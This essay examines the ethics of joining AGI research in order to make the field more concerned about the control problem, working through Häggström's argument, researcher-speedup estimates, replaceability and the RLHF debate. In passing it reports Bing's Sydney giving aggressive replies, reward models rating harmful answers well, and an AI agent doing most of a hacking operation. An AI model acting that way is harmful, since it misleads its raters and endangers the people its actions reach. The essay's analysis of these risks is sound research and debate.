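# Joining AGI Research to Make the Field Take the Control Problem Seriously: The Ethics of Influence from Inside

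## The argument and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks. Some people working to build it believe it could cause a catastrophe. One reason they give for continuing is that a worried researcher inside the field makes the rest of the field more careful. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gave an early and unusually frank version of this argument in *Superintelligence odds and ends III*, posted on his blog on 15 September 2014.

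Häggström is a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology. His post is one of a series commenting on *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines far more intelligent than humans. Häggström agreed with Bostrom that a breakthrough leading to such a machine would be terribly dangerous. He found it harder to say how fast progress should be, but on balance he thought slow progress would usually be better for humanity. Yet he had co-written papers with the AI researcher Claes Strannegård in projects whose ultimate aim was AGI. He asked whether he was "deliberately worsening humanity's survival chances" to do work he enjoyed or to promote his academic career.

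Häggström defended his decision to join AGI research by arguing that the speed of progress towards AGI matters less than how it compares with progress on what Bostrom calls the control problem: ensuring that an AI more capable than humans does what its makers intend and does not cause catastrophe. On this view, faster AGI research does no harm if control research gains enough at the same time. He also wrote that the proportion of AI researchers who cared about the control problem was "dismally low". By joining them, he raised it by one person and could influence others.

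He admitted that his two papers showed no hint of work on the control problem, and said only that the benefit would "probably" come in the somewhat longer run. He also wrote that he might be deluding himself, and presented the defence as what he tells himself. That admission deserves some weight, because his conclusion let him continue work he liked, a motive he had just treated as suspect.

The parts of the defence fit together less well than they first seem to. The ratio compares the speeds of control research and AGI research, whereas the head count is the share of researchers who worry about control. A worried researcher who works only on AGI raises the head count and slightly speeds up AGI research, but adds nothing to control research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten researchers in a field of a thousand are worried. A newcomer like this raises the share from 1 percent to about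 1.1 percent, but makes the ratio slightly worse. So the head count adds almost nothing to the defence unless the newcomer later moves to control research or persuades others to, which leaves the defence almost entirely dependent on influence.

For support, Häggström quoted the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (2014) records that Beckstead was then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Beckstead's intuition was that "any negative effects from speeding up technological development" would probably be small compared with the benefits of "putting people in place" who might shape the technical and social setting in which the technologies develop. He referred to "these areas" in the plural, so his view was about risky technologies in general, and he offered no calculation to support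 it. Häggström's quotation remains the best record of this view, because nothing in Beckstead's own list of his writings, *Blogposts and other*, is recognisably the original.

Beckstead returned to the subject in a 2015 post for the charity evaluator GiveWell. He discussed "differential technological development", Bostrom's term for the idea that the order in which technologies arrive matters, so one might speed up some and hold back others. Häggström's ratio is an example of this idea. Beckstead thought anyone's ability to predict such effects was highly limited, and he presumed by default that technological development is good. But in a 2017 interview with Robert Wiblin, *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, he was still urging safety-minded people to enter the field, for example through the residency at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories.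 By then he also had some power to act on his views. According to the EA Forum's short biography, he oversaw much of the work on global catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker.

### AGI, control and two kinds of research

In 2014 AGI research was a small academic specialty. The University of Gothenburg's *Artificial intelligence that imitates children's learning* introduced it to the public as a new field within AI, and explained that an ordinary AI program could not walk into an unfamiliar home and cook, clean and do the laundry. Strannegård's team had just won the Kurzweil Prize, an award for AGI research, for the second year running, with a program that learned basic arithmetic, logic and grammar from scratch. *A General System for Learning and Reasoning in Symbolic Domains*, a paper from the same group that Häggström did not co-write, states the goal of the field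 as general intelligence "at the human level or beyond". Its examples include multiplying 67 by 8 and finding the number that follows 8, 11 and 14, which could hardly have seemed physically dangerous to anyone.

The field gave the ethical question some attention. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introductory page at Temple University, lists the basic questions that every AGI researcher has to answer, including whether to build AGI at all, even once people know how.

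The control problem has a separate history. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* says formal work on it began in the 2000s, when writers such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky started to reason about AI systems as rational agents that act to maximise expected value. Such an agent pursues whatever goal it has, which becomes a problem if the goal conflicts with human interests and humans can no longer stop the agent. Most researchers now call much the same problem "alignment". Few of them said anything about it in the years around Häggström's post, so his "dismally low" was a fair description. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a funder's report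 from shortly after Bostrom's book, likewise found that mainstream computer scientists had barely engaged with the arguments.

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. Safety research is work whose main aim is to solve the control problem or reduce other catastrophic risks from AI. Because the first is defined by effect and the second by aim, a single project can be both. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an online essay about the AGI companies, stresses this overlap. It argues that methods for inspecting a model and bringing it into line with its makers' wishes also help engineers turn it into a better product, and that a researcher who studies a dangerous capability may give colleagues the idea of building it. By Häggström's own account, however, the papers were only capabilities research, so his defence had to rest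 entirely on the effect of his presence in the field.

### Five premises

Häggström did not set his reasoning out as premises and a conclusion. (Nor does it depend on the seven-step argument of Eric Drexler's, which he also mentions, for starting dangerous research early.) In general form, the influence argument is the claim that a safety-minded researcher, meaning one who thinks AGI could cause a catastrophe and wants the control problem solved first, may contribute to AGI research because being there makes the field more concerned about that problem. It goes through only if all of the following hold:

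1. One person's contribution to the danger is small.
2. The person's presence makes colleagues more concerned.
3. Concern changes what those colleagues do.
4. No other option open to the person does more good.
5. No moral constraint forbids the contribution.

Whether a contribution is small depends on its marginal effect, which is the difference between the world where this person does the research and the world where they decline. If someone else would have written the same paper three months later, the difference is three months on one paper. Most individual contributions look negligible by this measure. But one person's influence is also small, and the harm at stake is the death of everyone, so a contribution counts as small only in comparison with the good that the same person does by being there. Beckstead's intuition is that the good is much larger. The best reason to believe him is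 that researchers who worry about control are scarce. Where many people can do the technical work and hardly any of them worry about control, a worried researcher who takes a post that an unworried one would have filled adds a concerned colleague without much changing the field's speed. I would not rely on this too heavily, because colleagues tend to listen to people whose work they admire, and they admire work that few others could have done. The most replaceable researchers are therefore likely to have the least influence.

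The argument assumes that a worried researcher who joins the field makes colleagues more concerned. But colleagues may be reacting to Bostrom's book, or to the machines themselves. The premise holds only if they would have worried less had this researcher stayed away, and only if the newcomer does not gradually adopt their views instead. Progress seemed slow to Beckstead, who observed at EA Global's *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat* (2018), four years after Häggström quoted him, that mainstream capabilities researchers were not "stampeding" into safety work. *Counter-productivity and suspicion* (Stenseke, 2025) even defends not talking about the control problem, partly on the ground that efforts to solve it may defeat themselves unless they stay secret. Anyone persuaded by that would consider Häggström's influence on colleagues harmful.

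Researchers can also take the danger seriously without acting on it, as an early survey of AI researchers suggests. Slate Star Codex reported how respondents rated the value of working on the alignment of machines' goals, compared with other problems in the field. Twenty-two percent called it much less valuable and 41 percent less valuable, while about 8 percent called it more valuable or much more valuable. Yet about 29 percent thought it likely or quite likely that the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was broadly correct. The blog interpreted the results as showing that researchers found serious problems plausible but saw little point in working on them yet. A safety-minded colleague could persuade such researchers that the danger is real without changing what they work on. For the premise to be true, concern has to lead someone to take up control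 research, decline a dangerous project, or back capability restraint, which means slowing or halting the development of more powerful AI.

Influence has to pass through both stages, so the chances multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher has an even chance of making one colleague seriously concerned, and that a concerned colleague has a one-in-five chance of switching to control research. The researcher then adds an expected tenth of a researcher to control research while contributing one full researcher's work to AGI. This trade is much less attractive than the phrase "influencing others" suggests, though it could still be worthwhile if control research is so neglected that a little of it outweighs a lot of AGI research, which is roughly what Häggström believed.

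Häggström compared joining AGI research with staying out of it, but a mathematician worried about the control problem could also work on that problem directly. Few posts for that existed in 2014, but this soon changed. *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015), from the careers advisers at 80,000 Hours, reported that some organisations in the area now found researchers harder to come by than money, and described routes in through industry, universities and non-profits. Häggström himself seems to have come to favour this option. In a later, undated statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Olle Häggström*, he says the best he can do is try to contribute to solving AI existential safety. The premise about alternatives matters most to someone who thinks people ought to do the most good they can. On a more permissive morality, it may be enough that joining does more good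 than harm.

The premise about moral constraints is the one that Häggström's post leaves unstated. He asks only whether his involvement is "on balance beneficial", but many moral views hold that some acts are wrong even when their overall consequences are good. Two such constraints might apply here, one against exposing people to a risk of death without their agreement and one against complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong that others commit by contributing to it. If either rules out work on AGI, no amount of influence justifies that work. The premise is therefore true only if no such constraint exists or if none applies to a contribution this small and well-meant. In a 2025 manuscript, Häggström returned to the ethics of taking part.

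### From university papers to company products

Few of the people who face this choice today are professors with a side interest, and Dario Amodei's career illustrates the change. Open Philanthropy records that in 2013 he and two others discussed strategy with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation devoted to the control problem. It lists him as a scientific adviser and a research scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. He now runs Anthropic, which, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is a frontier AI company, meaning that it builds the most capable models. These companies race one another towards AGI, and some of their leaders and staff say openly that it could kill everyone.

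An engineer's contribution at such a company is larger in one respect, because the engineer works on the systems most likely to become dangerous, with far more computing power behind each idea than Strannegård's group had. It is smaller in another, because the company can hire someone else. Häggström's head count mattered because worried researchers were rare, and a newcomer has fewer colleagues left to convert in a company where many already share the worry.

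The link between researchers' concern and their conduct has probably changed the most. A professor who becomes alarmed about AGI can pick another topic for the next paper, but an employee works on what the company has decided to build. The company falls behind its rivals if it slows down, so individual researchers' concern does little unless it changes the company's decisions. Safety research is also now a career, both inside and outside the companies, which makes it harder to defend a capabilities job as the only way to be useful. The moral question is more pressing for someone who takes a salary to help build a particular product than for someone who publishes a paper that others may or may not use.

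The practical question remains unsettled. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, eleven experts disagreed about whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. One wished, with reservations, that AI companies would slow down; another saw weighty considerations "in both directions of comparable magnitudes"; a third thought there was currently no plan for stopping AGI from destroying the world. In May 2026, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, discussed AI careers in *Your Biggest Lever* on The Cognitive Revolution. About nineteen minutes of the conversation were about the trade-offs of working at a frontier company and the motives of people who do.

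## How much one researcher speeds up AGI research

Häggström put no figure on what his own work added to the pace of AGI research. His ratio does, however, imply a test for when joining the field helps. Call the pace of AGI research *a* and the pace of control research *s*, and let Δ*a* and Δ*s* be the changes that one person's decision makes to them. The balance moves in favour of control if

(*s* + Δ*s*) / (*a* + Δ*a*) > *s* / *a*

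which simplifies to

Δ*s* / *s* > Δ*a* / *a*

Control research has to gain proportionally more than AGI research does. One person makes a much larger proportional difference to a small field than to a large one, and Häggström's defence relies almost entirely on this.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people work on AGI, 100 work on control, and each field moves at a pace proportional to its headcount. A newcomer to AGI research raises *a* by 0.01 percent. If the newcomer then persuades one colleague to switch to control research, *s* rises by 1 percent and *a* falls back to where it started. If *p* is the chance of one such conversion, the condition becomes *p*/100 > (1 − *p*)/10,000. Any *p* above 1 in 101 satisfies it, so success need not be likely. For *A* people working on AGI and *S* on control, the threshold is *S*/(*A* + *S*), the share of all these researchers who already work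 on control.

That share was tiny in 2014, so a tiny chance of influence was enough. The argument weakens as safety teams grow. With 2,000 control researchers alongside the same 10,000, a convert raises *s* by only 0.05 percent, so the newcomer needs a one-in-six chance of converting someone.

Someone who joins AGI research and persuades exactly one colleague to switch to control research leaves both fields with the same number of researchers as someone who goes straight into control research. So unless the colleagues who switch are unusually good at the work, joining AGI research does better only if the newcomer expects to persuade more than one. A 1-in-100 chance may justify joining over doing nothing, but it falls far short of justifying it over working on the control problem.

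### Work that needs calendar time

If both fields double their pace, Häggström's ratio stays the same and AGI arrives in half the time. This is a problem because some control research takes years however many people work on it. A government cannot build a competent regulator in a month by hiring more staff, and researchers have to solve some theoretical problems one step at a time.

One of the experts whom 80,000 Hours asked about capabilities jobs gave an example in which a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and somebody destroys the world five years after AGI arrives. If the work accumulates steadily, those five years cover half the problem. The other half takes ten years before AGI, so an AGI that arrives sooner is fatal whatever the ratio between the fields. The expert concluded that speeding up capabilities uses up time that humanity needs.

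Gaining influence takes time too. Another of the experts observed that shorter timelines leave safety-minded people fewer years to reach influential positions, but also saw a benefit in having fewer organisations building AGI at the critical moment. A researcher who joins in order to rise and persuade therefore slightly shortens the time available to do so by speeding up the work.

### Nine hours

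A second calculation, also purely illustrative, converts the lost time into risk. Suppose 5,000 researchers are five years from AGI, so 25,000 researcher-years of work remain. One more researcher of average ability would bring AGI about nine hours sooner. If a year of delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, losing nine hours, or about a thousandth of a year, would raise it by 0.002 points. A 1-in-500 chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point would offset that increase.

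A researcher speeds up AGI research less if somebody else would have done most of the work anyway, and the speedup rises steeply with talent. The table repeats the calculation for a researcher whose work is 80 percent replaceable and for one who contributes as much as fifty others.

| Illustrative researcher | AGI arrives earlier by | Added risk, in percentage points | Chance of a one-point cut that repays it |
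|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no replacement | 9 hours | 0.002 | 1 in 500 |
| Average, 80 percent replaceable | under 2 hours | 0.0004 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Worth fifty others, no replacement | 18 days | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| Worth fifty others, 80 percent replaceable | about 4 days | 0.02 | 1 in 50 |

Even a 1 in 500 chance of taking a whole percentage point off the risk of a global catastrophe is a lot of influence for one person. If all 5,000 researchers had that much, they would together remove ten points on average. The 0.002 percentage points of added risk are not small in absolute terms either, because if the catastrophe kills everyone, they amount to 160,000 expected deaths among eight billion people. These calculations can't settle whether it is morally permissible to impose such a risk for the sake of a larger expected benefit.

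One expert in the 80,000 Hours survey made a similar estimate from an actual headcount. About 6,000 authors attended the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so one more person adds 1/6,000. The expert thought the benefits of having a worried person in the field were likely to be much larger than this, but added that the argument does not extend to whole companies or large funders. The estimate is weak because it gives every author equal weight. Another expert objected that the field has an "extreme concentration of talent", with its best people each responsible for a large amount of the total progress. On that view, the average is a poor guide for a gifted researcher, and the rows for someone worth fifty others are more relevant.

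Hardly anyone has published an estimate of their own effect. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, is an exception. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he "wildly" guessed that he was among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, though not among the top ten. He estimated that he sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during that period and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. At the assumed rate, four days add about 0.02 points of risk, which a 1-in-45 chance of a one-point reduction would offset. That is about ten times the average researcher's contribution, but it is still possible for someone with real influence on how companies handle the control problem to offset it.

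These results depend heavily on the assumption that a year is worth 2 points, a value nobody knows how to measure. The expert who did the NeurIPS calculation believed that shortening timelines today reduces safety only a little, in which case a researcher has almost no harm to make up for. If a year is worth 10 points, an average researcher needs a 1-in-100 chance and the exceptional one needs an even chance. The other major assumption is that research speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. Christiano thinks that adding people who work at the same time brings diminishing returns. If a 1 percent larger field moved only half a percent faster, every figure in the table would halve.

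A rare insight would be an exception to this pattern. One expert considered a researcher whose stroke of genius would bring AGI six months closer. By the estimate used here, that would offset even a guaranteed cut of one percentage point in risk. The expert answered that the researcher could choose not to tell their employer. This is possible, but it would be hard for someone whose standing among colleagues depends on having good ideas.

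### Would someone else have done it?

A person is replaceable to the degree that someone else would have done the same work if they had declined it. William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) gives the example of Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If the charity would otherwise have hired someone who saves nine, Sophie saves only one additional life a week. MacAskill applied the same reasoning to harm. An engineer at a petrochemical company adds nothing to emissions if the next applicant would have caused just as many, and an engineer who cares about the climate might cause fewer.

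His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. A safety-minded researcher cannot easily do the same, because the researcher needs colleagues' respect rather than money, and gets that respect by being good at the harmful part of the job. One expert in the 80,000 Hours survey advised spending at least 95 percent of one's working time doing the job well, because criticism from a high performer carries much more force. Anyone who follows that advice becomes harder to replace and speeds up AGI more than the next applicant would have.

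The 80 percent in the table could come from a 90 percent chance that the company fills the post, with someone 90 percent as productive. But a single comparison with the next applicant leaves out what that applicant would otherwise have done. Each replacement leaves another post to fill, which Todd (2012) called the "Iteration Effect" in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*. If a researcher turns down OpenAI, somebody may leave Google DeepMind to take the job, and somebody else may leave a university to fill the place at DeepMind. OpenAI and DeepMind then lose very little. The loss to AGI research as a whole depends particularly on whether the last person to move was already working on AGI or comes from outside the field.

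In its early years, 80,000 Hours sometimes used replaceability as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It backed away from this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), acknowledging that it had presented the idea too simply. If the top candidate turns down a job, the employer may find no one else at the same salary, or only someone clearly worse. Replaceability shows that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and in a very harmful job even half the apparent effect would be a lot of harm.

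This applies especially to AI companies, where talent is scarce. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) cites their high salaries and fast hiring as signs that a shortage of talent is holding them back. If so, an extra person increases how much work gets done, even if hundreds of others applied for the same job. According to the guide, replaceability is too hard to model to carry much weight in a decision. That seems right for senior researchers, but for a junior engineer in a pool of similar applicants, 80 percent does not seem absurd.

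### Which jobs bring AGI nearer

Some jobs also speed up progress more than others, which an average doesn't show. According to the guide, the overwhelming majority of roles at frontier AI companies speed up progress, including those in sales, fundraising and operations. Its 2024 revision ranks scaling up models first, which means training larger ones with more computing power and data. Better architectures, algorithms and data may also matter substantially. The guide gives a lower rank to post-training, the adjustments that engineers make after a model's main training run, although better products attract investment that pays for more research. That lower rank may be out of date. By 2026, reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from rewards, was a large enough part of making OpenAI's newest models that the company reported on the computing power used for it.

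80,000 Hours approached 22 people for its survey. Half answered, and several made finer distinctions than "capabilities or safety". One was most concerned about "AGI-bottleneck" work, which makes it cheaper to train large models that understand the world, for instance through better optimisers, lower-precision arithmetic or improved hardware. The same expert thought most academic machine learning fell outside this category and told students not to worry. By that standard, the small learning programs that Strannegård's group built in Gothenburg probably did almost nothing to hasten AGI, and Häggström's direct contribution was smaller than even the nine-hour figure suggests.

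Another expert singled out fundraising and publicity for an AI company as jobs that have a large effect on capabilities but teach few skills that transfer to safety. Three of the experts also drew attention to publication, because a published method speeds up every company instead of only the one that developed it. The strictest of the three thought it unacceptable on any moral theory to publish capabilities advances, release models openly, or make AI companies look so profitable that others start their own. This is a problem for an academic who hopes to gain influence through papers, as Häggström presumably did, because the papers other researchers admire are the ones they build on.

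The guide's rule of thumb is to avoid work whose primary effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, with exceptions for work that reduces risk by more. It also says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" for taking a job there, and treats such influence as a bonus on top of other good work. This comes close to rejecting the influence argument for ordinary employees, although the organisation behind the guide still recommends some jobs at these companies.

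### The dispute over RLHF

The research Christiano assessed in his footnote was largely safety research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate samples of a model's output, a second system learns to predict their ratings, and the model is then trained to produce output that would score well. Christiano wanted to find out where this fails, for example when a harmful answer looks good to the rater. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in the deeper difficulties. He reasoned that somebody had to build the basic method before anyone could study its failures or try anything more ambitious.

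RLHF also makes chatbots far more pleasant to use. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was roughly all that separated ChatGPT from the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3 and that ChatGPT succeeded because the public could talk to it directly. He thought that training on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well, and that the gap between what language models could do and what people believed they could do would have closed soon anyway.

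They also disagreed about replaceability. Christiano was confident that others would have developed RLHF, and named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this, but Habryka's objection also applies more widely. If the people who would replace a safety-minded researcher are also safety-minded, each can truthfully say "someone else would have done it" even though the group as a whole makes a large difference.

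Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for its aggressive replies. Relying on an outside writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, he concluded that Sydney was the product of the next best method after RLHF and was not commercially viable. If the guess was right, this is evidence against Christiano's view that simpler methods would have worked almost as well. It is weaker evidence that RLHF would have arrived much later without Christiano.

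Habryka and Christiano ended up closer on the size of the effect than they began. Once Habryka explained that he was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, Christiano was probably happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the extra money to go more directly towards AGI and saw some chance of a much fiercer race. At 2 points a year, one to sixteen weeks is about 0.04 to 0.6 points. A whole company produced that effect, and Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of it, so any individual's share is far below the top of the range. That share may still be many times larger than nine hours.

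Christiano conceded that most of the safety research he had hoped to build on RLHF did not work well on models of GPT-3's size, so he might have done better to wait until others had developed the method. He also wrote that the best case for thinking people like him did harm was their part in training language models at all, more than their work on RLHF. He still believed the work was worthwhile.

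*I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an online essay, goes further and argues that fear of speeding up AI has harmed safety research more than any resulting delay could justify. It contends that researchers who avoid alignment work with implications for capabilities will avoid the promising work, because working out how to build an aligned general intelligence involves knowing how to build a general intelligence. The essay doesn't estimate how much delay this caution produces, though its cost-benefit argument depends largely on that figure. A reply in the comments makes more practical use of replaceability, suggesting that a researcher with an important idea that others are bound to find can keep working on it privately and publish once somebody else has. The safety work then continues without giving capabilities researchers a head start.

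### When AI does part of the research

Headcount measures the pace of research less well once machines do some of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by October agents could finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models to users.

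Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers slightly different measures: how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the details. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and had its own model, Claude, grade how far each kind of task was automated. In August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

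Even if Claude instantly did the 26 percent of the work that it leads, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, unless AI also sped up the 74 percent that people lead. It evidently does so to some extent. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged AI to have made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Whether agents reduce the nine hours depends on whether there is spare computing power. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, 5,000 researchers with 3.1 agents each would amount to a workforce of 20,500. With spare computing power, a newcomer who also ran three agents would add the same share as before and still bring AGI forward by about nine hours. Without it, the newcomer's agents would only displace those of colleagues, and the gain would fall to about two hours. OpenAI names compute as one of the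 limits on its progress and writes that it may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

In August, OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model after signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, and other models took up about 85 percent of the freed compute. When compute is the limit, other work may similarly replace a dangerous project that a researcher refuses or talks a team out of. But the 85 percent figure covers only processor use over one week, and the substitute experiments may have been worth less.

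Automation probably widens the gap between how much different researchers speed up the work. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write, so the people who choose the direction now have more labour to direct. An engineer whose main skill is writing code matters less, because agents can supply more of it. Researchers with good judgement may not keep their advantage either. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026.

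People who improve the research agents are a special case because they speed up everyone who uses them. If a field has 5,000 researchers who all rely on the same agents for a quarter of their work, someone who makes those agents 10 percent faster raises the whole field's pace by about 2.3 percent, as much as adding more than a hundred researchers would. This looks like the least suitable job for a safety-minded person who is counting on having a small marginal effect.

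The same agents can work on the control problem, and OpenAI gives this as a reason for building them. If they speed up both fields equally, Häggström's ratio does not change, but institutions have less time to prepare. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume safety will keep pace with capabilities. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when the company published its September figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. If Pachocki is right about the danger, losing a week of preparation does more harm than it used to, even as the typical researcher becomes responsible for less of the lost time.

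The value of persuading a colleague to switch to control research also changes. In 2014 a convert added one person's labour. Now the gain depends heavily on whether the company also moves computing power to control research, because without it the new safety researcher has few AI agents to direct. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models, so even a modest allocation may help a lot.

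## Whether starting AGI research early gives society time to prepare

Häggström's post also mentions another defence of AGI research, in which an early start is itself the benefit. Bostrom sets it out in *Superintelligence* and credits it to Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology. Häggström wrote that he might use it to defend his own work, but that this kind of strategic thinking made him "very uneasy". For any dangerous technology X, the argument runs:

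1. X is very dangerous.
2. Making it less dangerous takes a spell of serious preparation.
3. That preparation will not begin until much of society believes that X may really come.
4. Much of society will not believe this until a large project to build X is running.
5. A project that starts earlier takes longer to finish, because the technologies it relies on are less advanced.
6. So an earlier start gives society longer to prepare, which lowers the risk further.
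7. So a serious project to build X should start now.

As Bostrom pointed out, the argument for starting AGI research early makes the danger of AGI a reason to hurry, though it looks like a reason to hold back. The argument has some appeal because governments seldom spend money on the risks of a machine that nobody is trying to build.

According to steps 3 and 4, society won't prepare without a large project. Both steps could be true even if a large project ran for ten years and the public ignored it. The conclusion depends on the stronger claim that a large project would lead society to prepare, and none of the seven steps supports that claim.

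Step 5 is about how long the project takes, not when it finishes. Suppose a project would take 22 years if it started today and 15 years if it started ten years from now. The early project takes seven years longer but finishes three years sooner. Society may get more warning, but the few people who were already preparing have three fewer years to work.

One person also cannot start a large research effort. Strannegård's group in Gothenburg was too small to alarm the public, so by joining it Häggström could only have sped up AGI research slightly, without giving society any warning. By 2026 the large effort has been running for years, and an argument for starting one early is not a reason to join it.

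### Two timelines

Whether an early start gives society more warning depends on what makes people pay attention. The table uses the same invented project, with today as year 0. In the first two rows, people take notice two years after the large project starts, whatever it has produced. In the last two, they take notice when the machines do something impressive, six years before AGI.

| What draws attention | Project starts | Society takes notice | AGI arrives | Years of warning |
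|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effort, early start | 0 | 2 | 22 | 20 |
| Size of the effort, late start | 10 | 12 | 25 | 13 |
| Visible capability, early start | 0 | 16 | 22 | 6 |
| Visible capability, late start | 10 | 19 | 25 | 6 |

If society's attention depends on the size of the effort, starting ten years earlier gives it seven more years of warning. In general, if starting a year earlier brings AGI forward by *k* years, it adds 1 − *k* years of warning. Drexler's argument works best when early researchers spend much of their time waiting for better computers, because *k* is then small. If attention depends on visible capability instead, the early start adds no warning, because the impressive machine and AGI both arrive three years sooner and remain six years apart.

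In practice, starting early might give society slightly more time between an impressive machine and a dangerous one. A project that starts late has faster chips from the beginning, so it might go from impressive to dangerous in four years instead of six. But an impressive machine attracts investors as well as regulators, and the investors' money shortens that time regardless of when the project began.

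The argument also assumes that more time to prepare is always better. This assumption is not stated in the seven steps, but *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists it as a separate premise. Some years are probably more useful than others. The seven extra years in the table fall between thirteen and twenty years before AGI, when researchers have hardly anything to test their ideas on.

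In a later working paper, Bostrom (2026) considers the best timing for superintelligence from the standpoint of people already alive. He finds that under many assumptions it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. His reason for speed differs from Drexler's. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

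### What made people take notice

The record since 2014 fits the capability timeline better. Large-scale work on AGI began in the mid-2010s, when Google bought DeepMind (2014) and OpenAI was founded (late 2015). *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites several studies that found a steep rise in newspaper coverage of AI from around 2014 to 2016, much as Drexler's argument would predict. But most studies of the period found the coverage positive on the whole, and one found that coverage declined after 2018, while the companies' efforts kept growing. Congress paid little attention. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a yearly survey, counts five witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017 and 18 in 2022.

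OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues gathered 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 popular English-language news sites and found that coverage rose tenfold in the six months after the launch and linked AI more closely with danger. The real increase may be smaller, because they found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. The number of witnesses in Congress jumped to 131 in 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes an "enormous increase" that year in attention to AI regulation at every level of American government. In November 2023, after Britain's AI Safety Summit, the United States and Britain set up the first AI safety institutes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025*.

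The effort to build AGI grew far less than tenfold in those six months. The difference was that anyone could now try the result, which is also why Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded. If he is right, a company could have warned society sooner by demonstrating what it already had, without extra research.

A defender of Drexler's argument could reply that the effort of 2015 was too small to count and the large one began in 2023. But much of the money for that larger effort came because ChatGPT had impressed investors, so visible capability still came first. Research effort and visible capability are hard to separate completely as causes, since ChatGPT itself required years of research, and nobody knows how people would have reacted if the same companies had started in 2025.

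AI capabilities then grew quickly. In 2025, about three years after ChatGPT's release, Anthropic disrupted a hacking operation. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* recounts that an AI agent had done most of the work in that operation by itself. By the following summer, AI was leading part of Anthropic's research.

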